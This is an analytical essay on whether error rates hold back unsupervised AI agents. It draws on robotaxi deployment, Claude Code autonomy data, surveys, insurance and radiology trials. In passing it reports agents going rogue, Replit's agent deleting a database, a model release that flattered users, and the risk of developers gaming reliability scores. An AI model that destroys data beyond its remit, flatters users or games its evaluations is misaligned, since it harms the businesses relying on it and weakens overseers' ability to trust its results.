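Waymo has always limited where its cars are meant to drive. They carry passengers only in areas it has mapped in detail, and it adds new areas and road types gradually. Before opening in a city, it tests the cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads. When the cars could not handle floods or freeway construction, it stopped offering rides in those conditions until its engineers could fix the problem.

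Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so that one sensor can detect what another misses. Simulation gives the driving software practice at situations that are rare on the road. Before each new software release drives without a human driver, Waymo tests it against fixed criteria and prepares a safety case, a documented argument that the release is safe enough.

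Tesla, by contrast, sells a driver-assistance system that the owner has to supervise, and plans to improve it until supervision is unnecessary. Waymo has called this approach a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo has an interest in saying so, but IIHS also warns about supervised systems, because watching a car that mostly drives itself is monotonous and many drivers trust it too much. Outside researchers can't yet compare the two approaches by crash rate, because Waymo is the only American operator that publishes its driverless mileage.

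Waymo's cars can request guidance from remote staff when their software can't confidently choose what to do. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that, of the seven operators Senator Ed Markey questioned, only Waymo used staff overseas.

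The staff respond to requests from the car but do not steer it. Some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at two miles an hour, although by February they had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes for each of 400,000 weekly rides. If an hour of their time cost $30, remote help would add about 88 cents to the cost of each ride. This is only a small part of the full cost, since Waymo also has to pay for the vehicles, their sensors, and the workers who clean, charge and repair them. But the estimate does show that human help can be cheap when the car's software determines when to request it.

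The construction zones exposed a weakness in that arrangement. A car that does not recognise a closed lane will not request help with it. Waymo's June fix therefore gave remote staff more ability to help once a car was already inside a construction zone.

### What carries over to office agents

Robotaxis show that learning systems can be reliable enough to do dangerous work without supervision, which refutes the strongest version of the error argument. They also support a weaker version, that such reliability takes a long time to achieve. It took eleven years to go from the first project to a public service in one city, and six more to reach half a million rides a week. Most of that time predates current AI models, so an office agent that starts with broad general knowledge may need much less.

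A business can restrict an AI agent the way Waymo restricted its cars. A retailer could let an agent approve refunds under $50 for one type of product, and add other types as its record improves. But while software can usually detect whether a car is on a freeway, it is harder to determine whether a customer's email is a simple refund request or the start of a legal dispute, so the agent may handle cases outside its limits without anyone noticing.

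Asking for help should carry over less well, because none of the agents in Princeton's tests was good at telling its failures from its successes.

Driving differs from other work mostly in how easily errors can be measured. A crash is a fairly clear event, companies have to report it, and decades of police records show how often people crash. Even so, three researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions to compare driverless cars fairly with human drivers. Few firms know how often their clerks make mistakes, and it may take years to find out that a business plan was bad.

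Waymo also repeats one job millions of times. If an agent handled 100,000 similar requests a year without an error, its error rate would be below 0.003% by the rule of three. If those requests fell into 200 equally common kinds, each with its own possible faults, there would be only 500 of each kind, and the upper limit on the error rate for each would be 0.6%. A varied job therefore takes far longer to test.

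In other ways, office work is easier to automate than driving. An agent that is unsure can almost always stop, whereas a car that stops on a freeway is a hazard. A firm can delay or undo many of an agent's actions, and it can run the agent alongside a clerk for months without letting it act. Most office errors also lose money rather than kill people, so many office jobs need far less than 99.999% reliability.

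Firms cannot safely assume that a repaired fault will stay repaired. Waymo owns every car in its fleet, has more reason than most companies to get such a fix right, and updated all its cars within two weeks in June, but they were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. A business that rents its model from a supplier has less control over changes to it and usually has less data. It would have to retest for old failures each time the model changes, and be able to take work away from the agent quickly, as Waymo did with freeways.

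## What do companies' own deployments show?

Waymo publishes how far its cars travel without a driver and how often they crash. The equivalent figures for an AI agent doing office work would be how many of its results took effect unchecked and how much the bad ones cost. Companies rarely publish either figure, so the best evidence on how much freedom agents have comes from an AI developer's usage records.

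### How much agents do between checks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls* from agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Both sets of data date from late 2025 and early 2026.

In half of its turns, Claude Code worked alone for less than about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. But the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

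People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening. Some may just have changed a setting, since Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default.

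Among tool calls by agents that customers had built, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, but it was nearly always right when it marked no one as involved, so the true share is probably below 73%. Calls marked as having no person involved may still not have been autonomous use, because a customer may have reviewed the finished work where Anthropic could not see it.

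People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex. The most complex tasks therefore had the least supervision, although they have the most steps in which small errors can add up. It is impractical for a person to approve every action when a task involves hundreds.

Anthropic found that only 0.8% of calls were irreversible. If those calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 40 calls would have a 27% chance of making at least one irreversible call, but they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as emailing customers. Anthropic did not measure how many calls were mistakes, so the figure does not show how often agents caused losses. Some of the riskiest calls also appeared to be security tests rather than real work.

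### Coding is furthest ahead

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Customer service, sales, finance and other fields each made up no more than a few percent. Counting tool calls overstates coding's share of agents in use, because a coding job takes many calls.

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. This is still assisted use, since a person reviews the code before it takes effect. The share of code a model writes doesn't measure how much of it goes live without review.

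Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined how people and Claude divided the work in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average.

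Claude also read the transcripts and judged whether each session had succeeded. A "verified" success needed hard evidence as well, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

| User's apparent expertise in the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

The two measures differ widely because many sessions leave no hard evidence, and because the second includes work that was only partly done. The share of sessions that fully succeeded is therefore uncertain. But 8% to 9% of sessions directed by a competent person did not succeed even partially, compared with 23% of those directed by novices.

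Some of an agent's apparent reliability therefore comes from its user. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The success rates in the table come from comparing similar tasks, but a session that went well may still have made its user look more expert, because Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user.

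Users increasingly gave Claude Code work that could do more damage. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The study left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Most of the unsupervised work is probably non-interactive.

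Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is rapid progress, but Claude Code still needed human help in a typical session.

### Customer service

Like a robotaxi, an AI customer-service agent does one kind of job many times, so a firm can learn its error rate fairly quickly if it checks the answers. But firms more often report a *resolution rate*, the share of conversations that the AI closes without handing them to a person. A conversation can count as resolved even if the customer gave up or believed a wrong answer. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares, and that conversation would probably have counted as resolved.

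Suppose an AI agent closes 700 of 1,000 customer conversations and hands the rest to a person. If it gives a wrong answer in 5% of the conversations it closes, it misinforms 35 customers. The firm then makes it harder to reach a person, and the agent closes another 100 conversations. These are more difficult, and it gets 30% of them wrong. The resolution rate rises from 70% to 80%, but the number of misinformed customers also rises, from 35 to 65.

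The best-known reversal is at Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month, which it said equaled the work of 700 full-time staff. It also reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries, which is better evidence than a resolution rate because customers with unsolved problems tend to come back.

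In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting too much weight on cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, so the reversal applied only to conversations that needed a person. Klarna's experience fits the break-even conditions, in which a firm can gain from automating most cases but lose by automating the last ones.

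### What company surveys measure

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat about letting AI agents change production systems, the live software that a business and its customers depend on. In July 2026, 75% of respondents from organisations with autonomous agents said that their organisation already let agents make certain changes after automated checks alone, or was building towards this within a year. The share fell to 56% in August.

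The 56% in August consists of 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes for specific low-risk agents or tasks and 24% that were still building the systems to do so. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. The fall could therefore reflect firms abandoning plans to allow unreviewed changes more than firms withdrawing permission they had already given.

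The samples are also weak evidence of a trend. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents. Even in a random sample of that size, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The respondents were volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and the two surveys used separate groups.

The fall was even steeper among respondents with the final say on buying AI, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share of the August group (53%, compared with 44% in July) does not explain it. But the share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between July and August. Real adoption seldom moves that fast, so the August group probably contained different kinds of firm.

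One finding, reported only in the August survey, bears more directly on reliability. Among organisations that test their AI before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal tests in the past year and then caused a failure that affected customers. This is consistent with the statistical limits of testing, but it is not an error rate, because it counts organisations and not releases. If each release had a 5% chance of such a failure, a firm with 18 releases a year would have about a 60% chance of at least one.

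Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue and affected their business or customers (Cawley, 2026). This share doesn't measure how often agents fail, because a company that had one small mishap in a year would count the same as a company that had hundreds.

In VentureBeat's August survey, 30% of respondents chose human review as the reliability investment that would grow most over the next year, and 21% chose automated evaluation. Plumb warns that these answers don't measure how firms divide their actual budgets, but they offer some evidence that few of these firms expect checking to become free.

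### Do clients still hire freelancers?

If AI can do a job well enough, clients may stop paying people for it. This should show up early in freelance work. *AI's first substitution*, by the economics team at Ramp, a company that handles business spending, points out that clients can stop posting freelance jobs without paying severance. Freelance tasks also tend to be well defined and need little inside knowledge.

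*扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Upwork told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Outside data on Upwork's job postings showed declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but the whole market fell by 19.1%, so AI's effect on simple jobs is hard to separate from a general decline.

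A more careful study, by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, gives a smaller estimate. It followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026 and found that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Education, job history and client ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

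The researchers' explanation, according to UCLA Anderson Review, is that AI narrows the gap between highly skilled freelancers and less experienced ones who use it. If they are right, some of the lost work went to people who charge less and use AI tools, and who can still check what the tools produce.

Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main figures from a study that OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for other postings in the same line of work and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, while freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The larger budgets therefore seem to pay mostly for more work. These are associations, and clients may be more likely to ask for AI in large projects.

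Demand for freelancers can fall even if agents fail most projects, as they did on the Remote Labor Index. A shop owner who used to pay a freelancer for product descriptions can now generate ten, discard seven and edit the rest. The freelancer loses that work even though the use is assisted, with the client reviewing the output.

Some clients then pay people to repair the results. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) relays that figure from *The Guardian*, along with freelancers' complaints that clients offer too little for the work. The increase could still amount to a small number of jobs.

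### What insurers will cover

Insurers lose money if they underestimate how often agents fail, so their terms are a useful check on what vendors claim. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through two common kinds of business policy, one covering injury and damage to other people and the other covering professional mistakes. Most clients have not checked whether they are still covered.

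AI exclusions in insurance policies may be hard to apply. AI now drafts marketing material and screens job applicants, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new wording. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants more precise terms because a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

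Cyber insurance does not fit agents well either. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) explains that most policies assume a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack on a server. An agent with valid access can delete a database without anyone breaking in, as Replit's agent did. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing the wording of their policies.

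Firms can buy separate cover from Munich Re, AXA XL and Armilla AI for specific AI risks, such as a model that underperforms or hallucinates. A start-up called Harbor plans to offer cover on stricter conditions. It would monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). Blocking actions would give Harbor some control over how often it pays claims.

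The refund example shows why insurers find this risk hard to price. Suppose a retailer wants cover against the $100,000 mistake, and its agent has handled 30,000 refunds without making it. By the rule of three, the mistake could still happen nearly once in 10,000 refunds, for an expected loss of almost $10 a refund. But the same record is also consistent with a rate of once in a million, for an expected loss of ten cents a refund.

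Common-mode failure makes insurance harder still. Thousands of insured shops rarely burn down on the same day, but if they all use the same agent, one fault in it could lead to claims from all of them at once.

An exclusion is therefore better evidence that insurers cannot estimate the risk than that agents often fail. Erin Kenneally says that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they write it in, and she founded a company to supply them with the missing evidence (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*). She has a commercial interest in this gap in evidence, but her business also depends on insurers wanting to fill it. Until they fill it, a firm without cover bears whatever losses the law and its contracts assign to it, which makes unsupervised AI work less attractive even if the model is reliable.

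### Successes are easier to find than failures

Most of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic studied its own product and used its own model to classify the results. It is unusually open about the limits of its reports, but they cover only one supplier, whose customers may differ from other firms. Companies also have more reason to announce AI projects that work than to disclose ones they cancel, and they can't report errors that nobody noticed.

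Firms also start with the easiest tasks. Suppose 80% of a company's customer requests are simple, and an agent gets 1% of those wrong and 20% of the rest. The company can truthfully report 99% accuracy if it gives the agent only the simple requests, but the error rate would be 4.8% if the agent handled all of them. A successful deployment is therefore poor evidence of how well the agent would do the work that the company left to people.

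Press coverage has the opposite bias, toward failures, because a deleted database is more newsworthy than a million routine refunds. We don't know the size of either bias, so we can't assume they cancel out.

### Errors are not the only brake

Firms would keep some human involvement even if agents never made mistakes. Anthropic's records of why Claude Code stopped and why users interrupted it help separate agent errors from the other reasons people are involved.

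| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
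| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Even a perfect model would need passwords and have to ask what vague requests meant. Corrections account for at most about a third of the interruptions, and that category includes facts Claude may have had no way to find. But users interrupt only over mistakes they notice, so the table doesn't count the ones they missed.

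Users' habits also affect how long agents work on their own. The longest turns in Claude Code lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users were gradually learning to trust the tool. It concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic compares the longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, since the first is how long the agent runs and the second is how long a person would need.

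METR's figure is also for tasks that the agent completes only half the time, so users who check on it during such long tasks may be acting sensibly rather than out of habit.

Coding's lead over other fields also has several possible causes. Tests make code easy to check, whereas Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take significant effort. This difference supports the argument that errors limit autonomous use. But software engineers were also the first to build agents, and their work was already on computers in a form that agents could use. A hospital would have to connect an agent to its records and satisfy privacy law before the agent's error rate became the main concern.

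Comparing tasks within one firm avoids some of this problem, because the firm's habits and legal duties stay largely the same from task to task. The firms in VentureBeat's survey that already allow unreviewed changes have the technology and the willingness to let agents act alone, but they allow it only for specific low-risk agents or tasks, where a mistake would do little harm.

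## Which observations would show that the obstacle is falling?

The clearest sign that errors no longer hold back autonomous AI would be firms ending human review of work in which mistakes are expensive and being no worse off for it. That evidence will come late, because a firm has to trust an agent a good deal before it ends review. Laboratory tests give earlier hints, but they measure the losses from errors less directly.

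### Nine indicators, strongest first

| | Indicator | Result that would count for | Result that would count against | When it would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human review withdrawn | Losses plus checking costs do not rise | Firms restore the review | Late |
| 2 | Losses per 1,000 unsupervised tasks, weighted by severity | Below the cost of review, large failures included | One large failure outweighs the savings | Fairly late |
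| 3 | Insurance priced on claims | Premiums fall for agents with good records | Exclusions and low limits persist | Last |
| 4 | Suppliers accept liability or payment by result | They pay customers' full losses | They only return the fee | Midway |
| 5 | Time horizon at 99% success | Hours, measured directly | Minutes, while the 50% horizon grows | Early |
| 6 | Success on every run of varied tasks | Ten runs out of ten on 99% of new tasks | Only average success rises | Early |
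| 7 | Stability when wording or conditions change | The error rate barely moves | Errors multiply | Early |
| 8 | Human interventions per task | They fall, and so do errors in audits | They fall because people check less | Early |
| 9 | Data and compute per added nine | Each nine takes a smaller multiple | The multiple stays the same | Earliest |

The top four come from real work, where someone loses money if the agent is worse than it seemed. Nobody bears that risk in a laboratory test, but researchers can run one years before a firm would dare to stop reviewing the agent's work.

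### Laboratory tests

The pass^*k* measure is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all *k* runs. If an agent succeeds in all ten runs on 99% of tasks, it fails between one and ten times on each of the others, so its overall error rate is between 0.1% and 1%. This result means little if the tasks are all alike or the model has seen them before. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating fresh variants, for example by renaming database fields, and repeating the test over time. They also warn that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures.

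A 99% horizon is useful to a firm if it is at least as long as the firm's own tasks. To confirm 99% success on ten-minute tasks, testers would need to see a model complete at least 300 different ones without a failure, which is more tasks than METR's collection contains. METR runs each task six times, but repeat runs add less information than new tasks. A published 99% horizon could therefore come from a fitted curve instead of direct measurement, and estimates from such curves have differed by a factor of 20.

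An agent can score well for stability even if it makes many more mistakes when requests are reworded. If it is right 99.9% of the time on standard requests and keeps 99% of that accuracy when testers reword them, it would score 0.99 on Princeton's scale. But its error rate would have risen elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%. For unsupervised work, testers should compare error rates instead of accuracy.

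The earliest sign would be a drop in the multiple of training data needed for each added nine of reliability, because developers could see it before they had a product. For example, a new method might need ten times as much data to go from 99% to 99.9%, where the old one needed 100 times as much. A single model that reaches 99.9% with less data than its predecessor would not be enough evidence, because the new method may have lowered the error curve without making it steeper, and the next nine would then take the same multiple of data as before. Even a smaller multiple could mislead if the developer had reduced the training data by using far more compute for every answer.

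### Records from real work

Human interventions are easy to count, but a fall in their number is hard to interpret. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in 100 tasks and its user corrects six. If a year later the user corrects only two in 100 tasks, the agent may have improved, or the user may have stopped watching closely. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2004 trial in which 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with prompts from detection software. They found barely half of the cancers, while a second group found 68% on the same films without the software. Many in the first group seemed to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that a film showed no cancer.

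Losses per 1,000 unsupervised tasks would be more informative to a firm. If an agent handles 50,000 refunds alone and makes 200 errors that cost $200 each, the firm loses $800 per 1,000 refunds. Having a clerk review 1,000 refunds would cost $1,500. But a single $100,000 mistake would raise the loss to $2,800 per 1,000. A firm that has so far avoided such a mistake by luck will report the lower figure, and no firm can report losses it failed to notice. So the figure is useful only if the firm also reports how many tasks the agent did, how hard they were and how the firm looked for errors.

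Losses from errors will usually rise when a firm ends its review, so it should compare the rise with what the reviewers cost.

### Ending the review of 20,000 refunds a month

Suppose a firm handles 20,000 refund cases a month. An agent decides each one, and a clerk reviews the decision before the firm pays. Each review costs $1.50. The firm would like to end the reviews, but a severe error, such as paying a large refund several times, costs it about $5,000.

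The firm first audits 1,500 cases and finds no severe error. By the rule of three, the agent could still make severe errors in up to one in 500 cases. That would be 40 a month, at a cost of $200,000, while the review costs $30,000. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, or two a month, the firm needs 30,000 cases without a severe error, so it would have to audit every case for about six weeks.

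At that limit, ending the review would save the firm money. If the agent also makes an ordinary $200 error in 0.4% of cases, and clerks catch 90% of both kinds of error, working without the clerks would save $30,000 a month and add at most $23,400 a month in losses.

The number of clean cases the firm needs depends on what share of severe errors the auditors recognise. If they recognise 90%, it needs about 33,000 cases, and if they recognise half, it needs 60,000, which takes three months. The clean record also comes from a period when a clerk might have stopped a fraudulent claim, and more people may submit such claims once they learn that nobody checks. The firm can guard against this by withdrawing the review in stages. If it picks the unreviewed cases at random, it can also compare losses with and without review.

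| Stage | Length | Cases paid without review | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six weeks | None | All 30,000, before payment |
| 2 | One month | 2,000 a month | All 2,000, after payment |
| 3 | Three months | 10,000 a month | A random 2,000 a month |
| 4 | Open-ended | 20,000 a month | A random 2,000 a month |

If the rate of severe errors jumped to one in 500, a sample of 2,000 would have a 98% chance of containing at least one. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance is only 18%, so the samples can reveal a sharp rise in severe errors but cannot replace the first audit. The samples cost $3,000 a month, which leaves a saving of at least $3,600.

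The firm should fix its stopping rules before it starts:

- If the agent pays out more than twice the usual amount in an hour, the payment system halts it.
- After one severe error, the firm reviews every refund of that kind until it finds the cause. If the error happens in stage 1, the audit has to continue to about 47,000 cases, or nearly four more weeks.
- After two severe errors in 30,000 audited cases, the firm reviews everything again. An agent that makes one severe error in 10,000 cases has an 80% chance of triggering this rule, compared with 4% for an agent that makes one in 100,000.
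- If the supplier changes the model, or the firm changes its instructions or tools, the firm goes back to stage 1.

The first three stages take five and a half months. If a supplier replaced the model every six months and the firm went back to stage 1 each time, the firm would spend only about two weeks of each half-year in stage 4. It would do better to pay for a fixed version of the model, if the supplier offers one.

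### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying a similar withdrawal of review. In January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to Healthesystems, doctors approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients they check every decision after it is made. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company checks only 10% of cases.

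If each patient counts as one case and doctors find no serious errors in 250 cases, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. If they check all of the next 1,000 cases and again find none, that upper limit falls to 0.24%. If they check only a tenth of those cases, it falls to about 0.9%.

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported the company's claim that its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. These numbers don't measure how often the system causes harm, because doctors also disagree over harmless details.

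Rating the medical risk of each disagreement between the AI and doctors gives better evidence. Doctronic supplied such ratings to the state, and about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported none worse than "minor-to-moderate" and no serious safety incidents. But doctors had approved every prescription, so the pilot had produced no record of unsupervised work. According to Perrone (2026), *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, the company expected in July to fully automate renewals soon. In August, doctors were still reviewing all of them.

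### Who pays when an agent fails

An insurance premium based on claims would pool the experience of many firms, most of which are too small to learn much from their own records. Such a premium will take a long time to appear, because an insurer needs about 70 claims to estimate their frequency to within 20%. At one claim per 10,000 tasks, that means 700,000 insured tasks, and more if the agents share a model and tend to fail together.

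Underwriters would also like to predict losses from test results. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* argues that this requires a proven link between a measurable signal and the frequency and size of losses, and its author has not seen anyone demonstrate one publicly. Some companies both evaluate AI models and insure them, so their evaluations are not independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a system for collecting incident data, setting prices and managing claims, but insurers would have to build much of it.

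The existence of an insurance policy is weaker evidence than a premium based on past claims. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but a new product has no claims history to base the premium on.

Suppliers can accept liability sooner, because they need only be confident in their product. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK, "We will take the risk." The maker of IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor, promises to compensate clinics for harm from the software's mistakes. Mousa explains that the promise holds only if the clinic follows the label, which requires an adult patient, clear photographs and no earlier diagnosis of the disease. The promise is good evidence about one narrow task.

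A promise to cover a general office agent would be harder to enforce. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts that customers will blame the developer and developers will say the customer set up the agent wrongly. A promise is also weak evidence if the supplier only returns its $1 fee after a $200 mistake, because it then bears 0.5% of the loss. A start-up can promise far more than it could pay. Payment by result is weak evidence too if the supplier is paid for every conversation its agent closes, including those in which the customer gave up.

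### Evidence that should change few minds

One successful demonstration is weak evidence of high reliability, because an agent that is right 99.9% of the time is only 1.11 times as likely to produce it as one that is right 90% of the time. If a company can film ten attempts and show the best, even an agent that fails half the time will almost certainly produce a good one. Benchmark scores based on the best of many attempts have the same weakness, except in work where a program can pick out the right answer.

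The number of pilots measures interest in AI. A company might be running 20 pilots because none of them has worked well enough to expand. In a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, only 19% of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models already score close to 100%, cannot show further progress. At that level, a few errors in the answer key can hide the difference between a perfect model and one that still makes mistakes.

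Users' approval is a poor guide to rare failures. Murphy and Underwood report that when Microsoft evaluates new models in part of its Azure cloud service, one test is whether enough employees click "thumbs up". This can catch outrageous answers but doesn't clearly measure quality. They also describe an OpenAI release that flattered its users, partly because the company had relied on their short-term feedback.

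### Radiology since 2016

Radiology has had ten years of forecasts, trials and products. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. He has since said that he meant only image analysis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

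The number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10%. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers had 7,469 open job postings in May 2026. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports an official projection that radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

These figures refute the forecast about jobs, but they are weak evidence about errors, because employment could have grown even with perfect software. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a doctor does the final reading, however good the software is. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Reading images took only 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals.

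Records of the software's performance are more useful. Mousa reports that a model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at hospitals other than the one that supplied its training data. Software for detecting cancer in mammograms did well in early trials, and by 2010 American clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from community clinics found that the software led to 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In 2018, Medicare stopped paying extra for its use.

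Newer software has done much better in a randomised trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned about 106,000 Swedish women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

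| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

In a trial of AI-supported mammography, the share of cancers that screening missed fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists' reading fell by 44% in interim results. Finding more cancer with less human review is strong evidence for assisted use, but the trial did not test autonomous use, because a radiologist still read every scan.

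In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. If a clinic's rate of detected cancers or of women called back moves outside set limits, Vara's monitoring system returns the clinic to having radiologists read every mammogram. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the main study behind the certification tested AI as an aid to radiologists, not on its own. Screening programmes can adopt the software only where national guidelines allow it.

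The result to look for is how often women develop cancer after software alone clears their scans, compared with women whose scans two radiologists cleared. These cancers can take two years to be found, so even a programme that switched to software alone in December 2026 would not have full results before the end of 2028.
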